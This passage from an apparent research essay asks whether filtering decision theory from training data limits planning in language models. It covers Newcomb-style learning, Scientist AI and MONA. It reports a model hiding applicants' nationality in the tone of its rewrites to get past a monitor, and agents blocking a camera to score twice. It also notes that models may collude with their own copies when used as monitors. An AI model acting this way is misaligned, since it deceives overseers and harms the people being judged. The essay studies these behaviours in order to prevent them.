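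Both scores are also close to zero. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) trained much smaller modern models by imitation on 400,000 attempts. On a very similar set of tasks, the model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 18.6% and the one with 4 billion solved 26.8%. When two models fail 19 tasks out of 20, their scores may not reflect a real difference in planning ability, because the few tasks they solve are probably those that need the least planning.

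The vintage corpus also isn't perfectly clean. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie answers Franklin Roosevelt and lists laws he signed after 1930. Levine and colleagues attribute this to later text that their filter missed. Some of that text may cover decision theory, though probably not much.

Before any training on repairs, the model's programming ability was very limited. Shown a few example Python programs, it could occasionally write a correct new one, but only a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. Its best result came when it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that the model understands inverse functions. The example also shows that, without the 100,000 demonstrations, the model was far from being able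 to repair real software.

The other vintage model of interest is GPT-1900, whose training included reinforcement learning on reasoning. It has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Its developer trained it further on physics texts and examples, then used a policy gradient to reward it for reasoning about observations that 19th-century physics can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 for one version on the developer's own physics test and warns users to expect good answers only about physics. The developer also tried to produce a general reasoner by reinforcement learning, but failed and blamed the weak base model.

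The developer's explanation is very plausible, although somebody who believes in filtering could read the result as evidence that old text is not enough. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared several vintage models on standard tests. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, most with four options, the GPT-1900 base model scored 23.9%, about what guessing would give. On the easier set it scored 36.7%, compared with 55.8% for talkie and 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model of similar size to GPT-1900. GPT-1900's corpus also contained fewer than 7 tokens per parameter, while talkie's had 20.

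A base model that weak would earn little reward to learn from. GPT-1900 also has no modern counterpart of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, so nobody can say whether modern text would have helped. Its failure is therefore not evidence that a starting model needs decision theory.

### The missing experiment

Levine and colleagues used reinforcement learning from an AI's feedback to make a conversational version of talkie, but the matched pair of models used for software repair learned only by imitation. GPT-1900 learned to reason through reinforcement learning but has no matched model for comparison. A direct test of whether planning depends on decision theory needs both a matched pair and reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks.

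The closest test is in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which compares base models pretrained with and without transcripts of multi-step tool use. Both models then received the same short training on demonstrations and the same reinforcement learning. The model pretrained on the transcripts trained more stably and reached a higher level of performance. This suggests that examples of agents at work matter even after reinforcement learning. The same design would be right for testing the effect of theory, but this comparison doesn't show whether theory matters, because it didn't vary how much theory the models were trained on.

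The first difficulty in adapting it is deciding what to remove. The filter should clearly remove textbooks, papers and forum debates about decision theory. It should also remove the thousands of programs in a corpus that implement dynamic programming, often with helpful comments, because Ruis and colleagues found that code strongly influences reasoning. It should keep recipes, chess games and project schedules. A token filter would be the better choice, because it could remove a passage on expected utility from a history of economics and keep the rest of the book.

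The developers would then have to check that the filter had worked. If the filtered model planned well, a sceptic could argue that it had learned decision theory from texts the filter missed. To rule this out, the developers could test the model on decision theory and calculate its compute slowdown on held-out texts on the subject. They would also need an unfiltered model for comparison. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes work on Evo 2, a model of DNA trained without certain viral genomes. Training it on those genomes later improved some of the abilities its developers had wanted to prevent, but nobody knows how well it would have done without filtering.

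Both models will probably need some demonstrations before reinforcement learning can start, and these can reintroduce what the filter removed. Luo and colleagues faced a similar problem when they taught a model trained on pre-1913 text to follow instructions. Answers written by a modern AI would have brought back modern language and ideas, so they built each answer almost entirely from words in a single historical passage. For planning, the demonstrations could come from a simple search program, or could show the actions without the reasoning. Otherwise a phrase such as "the expected value of checking first is higher" would teach the filtered model some of what the filter removed.

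The tasks should be ones where the theory could plausibly help, so they should include chance, hidden information and rewards that conflict over time. Suitable examples would be managing stock through a supply crisis or playing a bandit game with an unfamiliar story.

Rathi and Radford's slowdown suggests a good way to report the result. For any success rate r,

practice slowdown at r = updates the filtered model needs to reach r / updates the unfiltered model needs to reach r

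A value of 1.1 would mean that the filtered model needs 10% more practice, so the filter would offer little protection, while a value of 100 would make the filter a serious obstacle. If the filtered model never reached r, however long it practised, the filter would have worked as its designers hoped. A single comparison at the end of training would miss these differences, because two models can reach the same performance after very different amounts of practice.

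The experiment would also have to be much larger than the comparison between the talkie twins. If two models each solve about half their tasks, reliably detecting a gap of five percentage points takes roughly 1,600 independent tasks for each model, and a gap of two points takes nearly 10,000.

Nobody has done it, probably because experiments on pretraining data are hard to run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that they can be expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results.

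An inexpensive first experiment would be to give the two talkie models the same reinforcement learning on software repair. The vintage model already solves about 20 of the 446 tasks on each run, so it would earn some reward. With groups of eight attempts at each task, at most 31% of groups would contain a success, and probably fewer, since the successes are likely to cluster on the easiest tasks. If the vintage model caught up with the other model, that would show that the task doesn't require modern decision theory or most other text written since 1931. A failure to catch up would be inconclusive, because the cause could just as well be that the vintage model had never read a computer program.

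Small artificial settings would give researchers more control. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of written reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A researcher could add texts on the theory of sequential decisions to the pretraining data of half the models and see whether those models improved faster on the puzzles.

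Shen and colleagues also found that a model's loss after pretraining is a good predictor of its strength after a given amount of reinforcement learning. If the same holds for language models in general, removing decision theory should matter very little, because it is such a small part of the corpus that the average loss would hardly change. But the average loss could stay nearly the same even if filtering removed an essential component, and the experiment is meant to test that possibility.

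*ZeroHero* (2026) uses even less text. It trains language agents of up to 50 million parameters from scratch, first on a larger model's successful attempts at a task and then by reinforcement learning, without a general corpus. The larger model was presumably trained on text about decision theory, and its written reasoning could pass some of it on, so the demonstrations would need the same precautions as before. If these small agents planned equally well with and without the theory, it could still help a frontier model with harder problems. But if they learned much more slowly from practice without the theory, that would be a good reason for funding the full experiment.

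## What explicit decision theory adds to a model that can already plan

The fourth premise of the argument against filtering, that explicit theory adds little to practical planning, is probably false when stated that broadly. A model that can write code can turn a theory of planning into a planning program, and it can apply a general method to problems it was never rewarded for solving. Practice can also teach the wrong lesson about some decisions in which somebody predicts the agent's choice.

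### Writing a planner instead of planning

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write part of a planning program that used greedy best-first search. This search keeps a list of the situations it has found, each with an estimate of how many actions remain before the goal. It repeatedly takes the situation with the lowest estimate and adds every situation that one more action could lead to, until it reaches the goal.

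Planning researchers call the rule that produces the estimates a heuristic. A good heuristic leads the search almost directly to the goal, but with a bad one the search explores unhelpful states until it runs out of time or memory. A heuristic is a rough estimate of a state's value in the Bellman equation, except that it estimates remaining cost instead of future reward.

The models wrote their heuristics in Python. Each prompt contained the rules of a domain, two example tasks, sample heuristics for two other domains, parts of the planner's code and a list of common mistakes. Each model wrote 25 candidates per domain, and the team kept the one that solved the most training tasks. They then tested it on 90 other tasks, most of them much larger. In Blocksworld, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488.

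| Source of the heuristic | Planner written in | Tasks solved, of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind search) | Python | 120 |
| FF, a standard heuristic | Python | 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Python | 283 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Python | 305 |
| Best traditional heuristic | C++ | 324 |
| Best heuristic learned from training tasks | C++ | 371 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Python | 373 |

DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved the most tasks, even though they ran in a slow planner built for teaching and their closest competitors ran in heavily optimised software. Its 200 candidate heuristics cost about $6 in total.

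The Spanner domain shows what a good heuristic can add. An agent walks down a corridor, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the far end. It can't turn back, and each spanner works only once, so walking past a spanner it needs makes the task impossible. Each traditional heuristic solved 30 of the 90 tasks. DeepSeek-R1's heuristic, which assigned each loose nut the nearest available spanner and added a large penalty if none was left, solved 70.

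DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were built from the same pretrained model, so their pretraining presumably included the same texts on planning. The 90-task difference between them must come mostly from later training, which for R1 included a great deal of reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning seems to have made R1 better at using theory.

R1 also did better overall by writing a program than by planning unaided, but not in every domain. In Corrêa and colleagues' later test of direct planning, which used new tasks of similar sizes from the same eight domains, R1 solved 44% without tools. The heuristics it wrote solved 52%. They did far better in Blocksworld (73% against 42%) but far worse in Childsnack (24% against 73%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, solved 68% by planning directly, so a stronger planner can do without the program, though it could presumably also write a better one.

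The approach also works outside classical planning. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applied it to problems that involve quantities such as fuel, and the resulting planners matched the best specialised ones in many cases.

This evidence counts against the premise, because knowledge of how search works helped a model with tasks it could not solve step by step. It is much weaker evidence for filtering. Corrêa and colleagues supplied the search program, explained in the prompt what a heuristic was for, and included two examples, so a model trained on filtered text would have received the same help. An agent with a computer could also install an existing planner and run it without knowing how it works.

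### Applying a method without practice

Suppose a model that has practised only software repair has to advise a company on whether to drill a well. Drilling costs $1 million, and there is a 30% chance of finding oil worth $3 million. The expected gain is 0.3 × $3 million − $1 million = −$100,000, so the company shouldn't drill without more information. A survey would show for certain whether there is oil. The company would then drill only if there was, which gives it a 30% chance of gaining $2 million, or $600,000 on average. The survey is therefore worth buying at any price below $600,000.

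Practice at software repair may well teach a model to investigate before committing itself, and that habit would favour a survey here. But the model needs either decision theory or a lot of practice with surveys to work out the price above which the survey isn't worth buying.

Decision theory can also expose faults in a model's own choices. Suppose an unnecessary treatment does a quarter as much harm as failing to treat a sick patient. Treatment is then right only if the chance of illness exceeds 20%. A model that puts the chance at 10% and still recommends treatment has made a mistake somewhere, and it can discover this before anyone is harmed. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) proposes checking for such faults by asking a model for both its probabilities and its decisions and testing whether they are consistent. A model that knew this method could apply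 it to itself, but because of the knowing-doing gap, it might not act on the result.

### Newcomb's problem

Practice helps least with decisions that an agent faces only once and that depend on what someone else expects it to do, such as whether to give in to a threat or whether to keep a promise after the other side has done its part.

Philosophers study such decisions through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives the usual version. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

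If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the average winnings are

box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence about the world, including what is in box B, and so favours taking box B alone. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes, and so favours taking both boxes, which yields $1,000 more whether or not the million is already in box B. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the dilemma as a conflict between maximising expected utility and the principle of dominance, which is to take an option that is better whatever the facts are.

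The set-up is artificial, but copies of a language model can face nearly the same situation. When a model reviews work by another instance of itself, its own choice is strong evidence of what the other instance would choose.

### What reward teaches when the environment predicts the agent

A developer could simulate Newcomb's problem and let an agent practise it thousands of times. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), worked out what the agent would learn. In their version, the predictor knows the agent's policy, which is the probability x of taking one box, but can't foresee the result of each random draw. With smaller prizes, the average rewards are

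one box: 10x

two boxes: 10x + 5

For any given x, taking two boxes pays 5 more. But the agent's average reward over all its choices is

x × 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

This is highest when x is 1. An agent that always takes one box earns 10 a round, and an agent that always takes two earns 5.

Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, such as Q-learning, which estimate the value of each action and favour the one with the highest estimate. Taking two boxes keeps giving such a learner more reward than taking one, so it takes both boxes more often. The predictor then fills the second box less often, and the learner's reward falls towards 5.

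They proved that learners of this type can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one in which every action the agent takes is the best available given that it has that policy. If the agent never stops exploring, the only such policy in this problem is to always take two boxes. An agent that stops exploring early might settle on one box by luck, because it no longer tries the alternative. The Bellman optimality equation also fails here, since it assumes that rewards depend on the situation and the action, not on the policy.

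In some problems the learner never settles on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the agent must choose one of two cities, and Death has gone to the one he predicts the agent will choose. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, but an agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't adopt it and keeps switching between the cities. In a lopsided version of this problem, though, an ordinary learner that reduced its randomness slowly enough did learn the best probabilities for choosing each city.

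Bell and colleagues left out policy gradient methods, which developers mostly use for language models, but their example is simple enough to work through. The ordinary formula assumes that a change in policy leaves the environment unchanged. It therefore calculates the effect of raising x as the difference between the two actions:

10x − (10x + 5) = −5

The true effect is +5, since the total is 5 + 5x. The ordinary formula leaves out the 10 that the agent gains because the predictor responds to the change in x. Training therefore pushes the agent towards taking two boxes and lowers the reward it is supposed to raise. GRPO has the same fault because, within a group, attempts that take two boxes score higher on average than those that take one.

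The result reverses if the predictor can foresee each individual choice. Attempts that take one box then earn more, so ordinary training favours them. This is probably why unmodified learners in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) learned the choice with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem. When two copies of a language model sample their tokens separately, they share a policy but may choose differently, so they are closer to the case Bell and colleagues analysed.

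The same thing can happen on a road. A self-driving car might test careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days and find that careful driving adds little time to its journeys. Once other drivers learn that this type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it and make its journeys longer. The trial would miss this delay because the other drivers couldn't tell how the car would drive that day.

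These results limit the argument's first premise. Reward strengthens the actions that do better than the alternatives under the current policy. When the environment responds to the policy, those actions may not belong to the best policy. An agent that knew some decision theory could notice that the predictor's behaviour depends on x, do the short calculation above and take one box, which it wouldn't learn to do from more ordinary practice.

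However, the people who set the rewards can introduce a decision theory of their own. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer. If the overseer bases the score on expected utility, two decision theories are involved, the one the agent uses to choose an action and the one the overseer uses to evaluate it. A developer who gives high scores for taking one box in Newcomb's problem can therefore train that behaviour in a model that has never read about the problem.

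### What current models know and prefer

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) measured models' skill and attitudes separately in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. The skill questions, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given scenario, have correct answers. The attitude questions ask what the model itself would choose. The current set, now named DTBench, has 407 skill questions and 130 attitude questions, according to Epoch AI. Most of the questions are new, so a model can't simply remember the answers, but it can score 40% on the skill questions by guessing.

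More skilled models tended to give answers that agreed with evidential decision theory. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own recent models, and found that both skill and agreement rise when a model spends more computation on a question. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the skill questions correctly.

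Human experts' choices don't support the idea that better reasoning leads to taking one box. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026), an informal test of seven leading models, cites a 2020 survey in which more professional philosophers chose both boxes (about 39%) than chose one. All seven models chose one box. The post suggests several reasons, including that people who write about decision theory online may favour that answer more than philosophers do.

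The post also reduced the million dollars to $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking box B alone is worth $990.99 on average, and taking both is worth $1,010.01. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and the other models did not. Grok calculated the same averages as DeepSeek but still took one box, so knowing how to do the calculation did not determine the choice.

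Anthropic's transcripts are the best evidence that models draw on what they have read. At its highest effort setting, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned functional decision theory in most of its answers on attitudes. Under this theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what this theory or a close relative recommends. In 90 of them, it concluded that functional and evidential decision theory recommend the same choice, and it always made that choice. In the other 12, it concluded that they recommend different choices, and it followed functional decision theory ten times.

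One problem on which they disagree involves blackmail. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million if exactly one of two things is true: a scandal is about to cost the agent $150 million, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. Once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But if scandals occur 1% of the time, an agent whose policy is to pay loses $100.5 million on average, while one whose policy is to refuse loses $1.5 million. Mythos 5 refused, and its reasoning included this kind of argument. It also recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they favour refusing, and described refusing as the expected answer. A model trained without the paper could still have found the argument, though it would have had no verdict to recall.

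### Playing against something similar

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested choices more directly. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt gave a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the two players were.

Without a score, eight of the nine models nearly always defected. With a score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then went back to defecting as the score rose further. Each setting had only ten trials, so the percentages are rough.

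The models mostly justified cooperating by their own interest and seldom by the good of both players. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. If a player expects the other to match its choice with probability b and otherwise to defect, it gets 3b on average from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating is better when b exceeds 1/3. If it expects the other to match with probability b and otherwise to do the opposite, cooperating is better only when b exceeds 5/7. Most of the models that calculated made the first assumption, and a few made the second.

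The models didn't apply this reasoning very carefully. Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, which a careful player would have ignored.

### What a filter could change here

A filter for decision theory would probably have a large effect on how a model answers DTBench's skill questions, at least if the model couldn't look anything up. Its effect on what the model chooses is much harder to predict. People take one box in Newcomb's problem without having read any theory. Nozick put the problem to friends and students, and wrote that almost everyone found the answer obvious but that they split almost evenly on what it was. The idea behind cooperating with a similar player also appears in everyday moral advice to consider what would happen if everybody did the same. A filter for decision theory would not remove all of that advice.

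Reward could then influence the choice more than the corpus does. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning encourages causal decision theory because it selects actions for the reward they bring about, and the calculation for Bell and colleagues' example supports this. A filtered model trained on many games against copies of itself might learn to defect. An unfiltered model with the same training might not, or might at least be able to explain what is wrong with defecting.

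Anthropic points out that models that lean towards evidential decision theory may cooperate with one another without communicating, which would make them harder to use as monitors of each other. The same leaning could also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them. Filtering decision theory out of the training text might therefore change how copies of a model behave towards each other, even if it didn't change any of their scores for ordinary planning. This is the best remaining reason to filter it, but nobody has shown that doing so would move behaviour in the desired direction.

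### Working the theory out again

A model that is good at mathematics might rederive whatever the filter removed. The Bellman equation, for instance, follows from splitting a sum. Let G be the discounted return from now on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Every term after the first contains a γ, so

G = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …) = r₀ + γG′

where G′ is the return from the next step onwards. For a fixed policy, taking averages gives

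V(s) = E[r₀ + γV(s′)]

so the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Now suppose the agent wants the best possible policy. Later choices can't change the reward it has already received, so whichever action it takes first, it should do as well as it can from s′ onwards. It should therefore take the first action with the highest total:

V*(s) = max over a of E[r₀ + γV*(s′)]

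This is the Bellman optimality equation, written for states instead of for actions.

Current models can do the algebra needed to rederive the Bellman equation. The strongest ones have recently proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. But most of those conjectures were already written down, and thinking of a new concept is a different achievement. Anyone rederiving the equation has to decide that the value of a state is worth defining, and after that the proof takes a few lines. Expected value was centuries old when Bellman developed dynamic programming, which suggests that the value of a state is a less obvious concept than it looks in hindsight.

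A filtered model would start from a better position than Bellman's predecessors. Its corpus would still include recursive programs, and chess endings that players analyse backwards from checkmate. It would also have a particular problem to solve, such as finding the shortest route through a network, which would narrow its search for a useful idea. A strong model would probably rediscover working backwards when a task required it.

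It is less certain that a model could solve Newcomb-like problems without explicit decision theory. Philosophers argued for years before they distinguished evidential from causal decision theory, and functional decision theory appeared almost half a century after Nozick's paper. But a model facing one particular problem doesn't need the general theory. The arguments for taking one box and for taking both fit in a few lines of arithmetic, and so does the comparison of policies in the blackmail problem. It is harder to notice, in the middle of an ordinary task, that somebody's prediction of the agent's choice affects the outcome.

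### Looking it up

A model with a search engine can look up what filtering removed instead of rediscovering it, and models can make good use of information they are given. In Corrêa and colleagues' experiment, R1 received an explanation of heuristics in its prompt and wrote programs that beat the standard ones. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could also use biology supplied in a prompt.

A model can look up a decision problem without knowing the technical term for it, but it has to recognise that it has a question. A model that has never seen the phrase "value of information" can still search for whether to pay for a survey before drilling. It is less likely to search if it doesn't realise that it faces an unusual kind of decision. For example, a reviewer that treats another instance of itself as a stranger has no reason to look for papers on playing against copies. Lookup is therefore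 a good substitute for memory in ordinary planning, but in problems involving prediction the model may never think to search.

### A higher limit or a faster start

In most practical tasks, the environment doesn't respond to the agent's policy, and the agent has plenty of opportunity to practise. In these tasks, theory seems mainly to speed up learning. The closest evidence comes from Guez and colleagues' maze experiment, where a network with dynamic programming built into its structure was far ahead early in training and slightly behind at the end. Knowledge built into a network differs from textbook knowledge, but it would be surprising if textbook knowledge helped more.

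Once a model has practised enough, decision theory may only describe what it already does. Mikulik and colleagues' bandit networks got almost as much reward as a Bayes-optimal agent, though they could not state any of the theory. That description is still of some use to the people overseeing the model, because a model that can explain its choice in terms of probabilities and utilities gives them something to check. Filtering the theory out of the training text would also remove the model's ability to give such an explanation.

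Theory can raise the limit on a model's performance when a task is too large to plan step by step and the model can run code, as in the larger Blocksworld problems. It can also do so when practice leads away from the best policy, as it does for Bell and colleagues' learners. Filtering the corpus would do little in the first case, because the model can find planning software and explanations of it when it needs them. Filtering might make a real difference in the second case, but it could leave a model that has learned from reward to defect against its copies and has never read the case against defecting.

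## Limits on planning applied outside the corpus

If reinforcement learning teaches a model to plan, a developer who wants a model that plans less has to change that training. The most drastic change is to leave out outcome-based reinforcement learning. Milder changes are to count rewards over a shorter period or to limit the tasks the model trains on. Each change would remove some ability that customers would pay for.

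### A predictor with no reward for outcomes

The best-developed plan for doing without such training is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ways a system can act on the world) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They think people could lose control of an AI only if it had all three. Their design keeps the intelligence, allows very few affordances and tries to eliminate goals.

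The central component of Scientist AI, a proposal from Bengio's co-led nonprofit LawZero, is the Predictor, a model that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05.

Before training, a program would relabel the text, marking measurements and proofs as facts and nearly everything else as a record that a certain person made a certain claim. The Predictor would then learn to explain why people wrote what they wrote, whereas a language model learns to write like them. Unlike filtering, relabeling would keep a textbook on decision theory in the corpus as a record of what its author claimed.

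The training score depends only on a fixed set of data, never on what happens after somebody uses an answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this consequence invariance. LawZero explains the reason with the example of a footballer predicting the result of his own match. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A model rewarded for predictions that come true after release could likewise learn to bring about what it predicts, so consequence invariance excludes any reinforcement learning on real outcomes.

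Planning happens in a scaffold, which is ordinary code that people can read. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, while the Predictor forecasts the consequences. The scaffold also runs a safety check before it releases anything. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

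Progress in 2026 has been mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues proved a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit even with the safety check in place:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with about the same training score, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the Predictor acts as the safety check on a chatbot, and serious harm would require it to wrongly pass 100 replies to each of 100 users, which is 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share making all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000.

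The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer the number only as an illustration. The illustration is optimistic, because a single misconception about what counts as harm could produce all 10,000 mistakes together. Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice, and the relabelling program exists only as a list of requirements. In September, though, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany to build the system, part of it for computing.

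The proof is about hidden goals, and a Predictor without goals may still know a great deal about planning. To forecast what people do, it has to model people who plan. The Leela chess network learned some look-ahead by imitating the results of a search, and a model could likewise learn some by predicting human text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that even a language model with no further training can pursue a goal if a program states the goal in each prompt and carries out the reply. A user could do much the same with Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next.

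A program could plan even more directly by querying the Predictor for the probability of success after each possible plan and choosing the plan with the highest probability. In the earlier example with actions A and B, an accurate Predictor would give 1 for "A, then D" and 0.3 for B, so the program would choose A and then D, planning well without reinforcement learning. For long tasks there are too many plans to list, so the program would need a search procedure, which someone who knows the theory would have to write.

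Scientist AI therefore changes where the planning takes place and who can inspect it, more than how much planning the whole system can do. That still helps a lot if the worry is a model that plans in secret. Nobody appears to have published results from a full-scale Predictor, so how much performance is lost is unknown. The short-term plan in the 2025 proposal is to fine-tune an existing frontier model to act as a safety check on other systems, and that model would presumably keep whatever planning ability it gained in earlier training.

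### Rewarding only the next step

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, uses reinforcement learning but prevents later rewards from training earlier actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*MONA*, 2025) developed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want.

At step t, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

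E[ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … ]

which includes all the rewards still to come. MONA favours the action with the highest

rₜ + approvalₜ

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

In the A/B example, A earns nothing immediately and B earns 0.3 on average, so an agent trained on immediate reward alone would choose B. If the overseer sees that A makes D possible and gives it an approval of 0.8, the agent learns to choose A, even while it is still bad at the second choice, which is when ordinary training pushed it towards B. But if the overseer doesn't see the point of A, the agent never learns to choose it. MONA limits the agent to plans that make sense to the overseer, and these may be quite long.

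One of the team's experiments used loan applications. Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The team had invented the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. An agent could therefore outscore an honest one by conveying the nationality in the rewrite without the monitor detecting it.

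With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model did this in all five training runs. It didn't need to name the nationality because it conveyed it through the tone of the rewrite. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with the same figures, it warned that there was very little disposable income. The monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the team swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's performance dropped sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality.

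The MONA model had the same data and rewards, but the reward for the final decision did not train the rewrite. It scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference. This example of planning has only two steps, but it has the essential feature, because the tone of the rewrite is useful only because of a later decision. The model learned to use tone only when the reward for that decision also trained the rewrite.

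The protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In another version, a frozen copy of the model finished each application, and the team used the resulting reward as approval for the rewrite. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced a different experiment from the original work and began to test approval that a model learns to give. In this experiment, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. In the original version, agents that optimised over more steps learned to block a camera with one box so that they could score twice, while agents that optimised only the next step didn't. When the approval was noisy, though, agents needed to optimise over more steps to do the task well.

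MONA does not limit planning within a single step, which lasts until the environment responds or gives a reward and can contain thousands of words of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on mathematics problems that it answered in one response, so each problem was a single step and MONA would not have changed the training. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that, even across several steps, short-sighted training can produce behaviour with a longer horizon, just as models trained to predict one token at a time write coherent paragraphs.

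MONA also costs more to run, because a person or an automated system must judge each step. In Zhang's example of software repair, an attempt took about 64 turns, so a group of eight attempts would need about 512 judgments, while ordinary training needs eight test runs. A cheap model could supply most of the judgments, but the agent may then learn to take steps that the model rates highly, whether or not they are good.

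MONA also steers a system away from brilliant moves that an overseer would not approve beforehand. One example is the 37th move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, and see it as preparation for models whose plans people can no longer follow.

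### Restricting the training tasks

A developer could also restrict ordinary reinforcement learning to selected tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discusses limiting agency in a related way, by keeping a system's intelligence narrow. The system can be trained on limited data for one job or distilled from a general model. Developers already build medical systems and self-driving cars along these lines. The paper cautions that narrowness doesn't remove the risks entirely.

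How well this would work for a language model depends on how far planning carries over from the permitted tasks to others, and the evidence on that is mixed. PlanningBench found that practice on 300 problems improved planning on other tests, though both the training problems and those tests included some about travel. Wu and colleagues' largest model became much better at arranging trips but, with most of the rewards they tried, slightly worse at searching for facts. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, practice at combining string functions doubled a model's accuracy on number puzzles, but only if the model had already learned the basics of the puzzles.

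The last result suggests that practice carries over when a model already has the parts of the new task. This would make restricting the practice tasks less effective for a model trained on a general corpus, which supplies the parts of almost every task. For example, a language model that practises only on warehouse schedules might apply the same habits of ordering steps and checking constraints to organising a conference, because its corpus covers conferences. A Sokoban agent can't do this because it has no information about conferences. Restricting the tasks probably works best in a system whose knowledge is also narrow, such as one that only steers a car.

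Training a model only on short tasks would not reliably keep its plans short either. Yuan's model was trained only on combining pairs of functions and still got much better at combining three.

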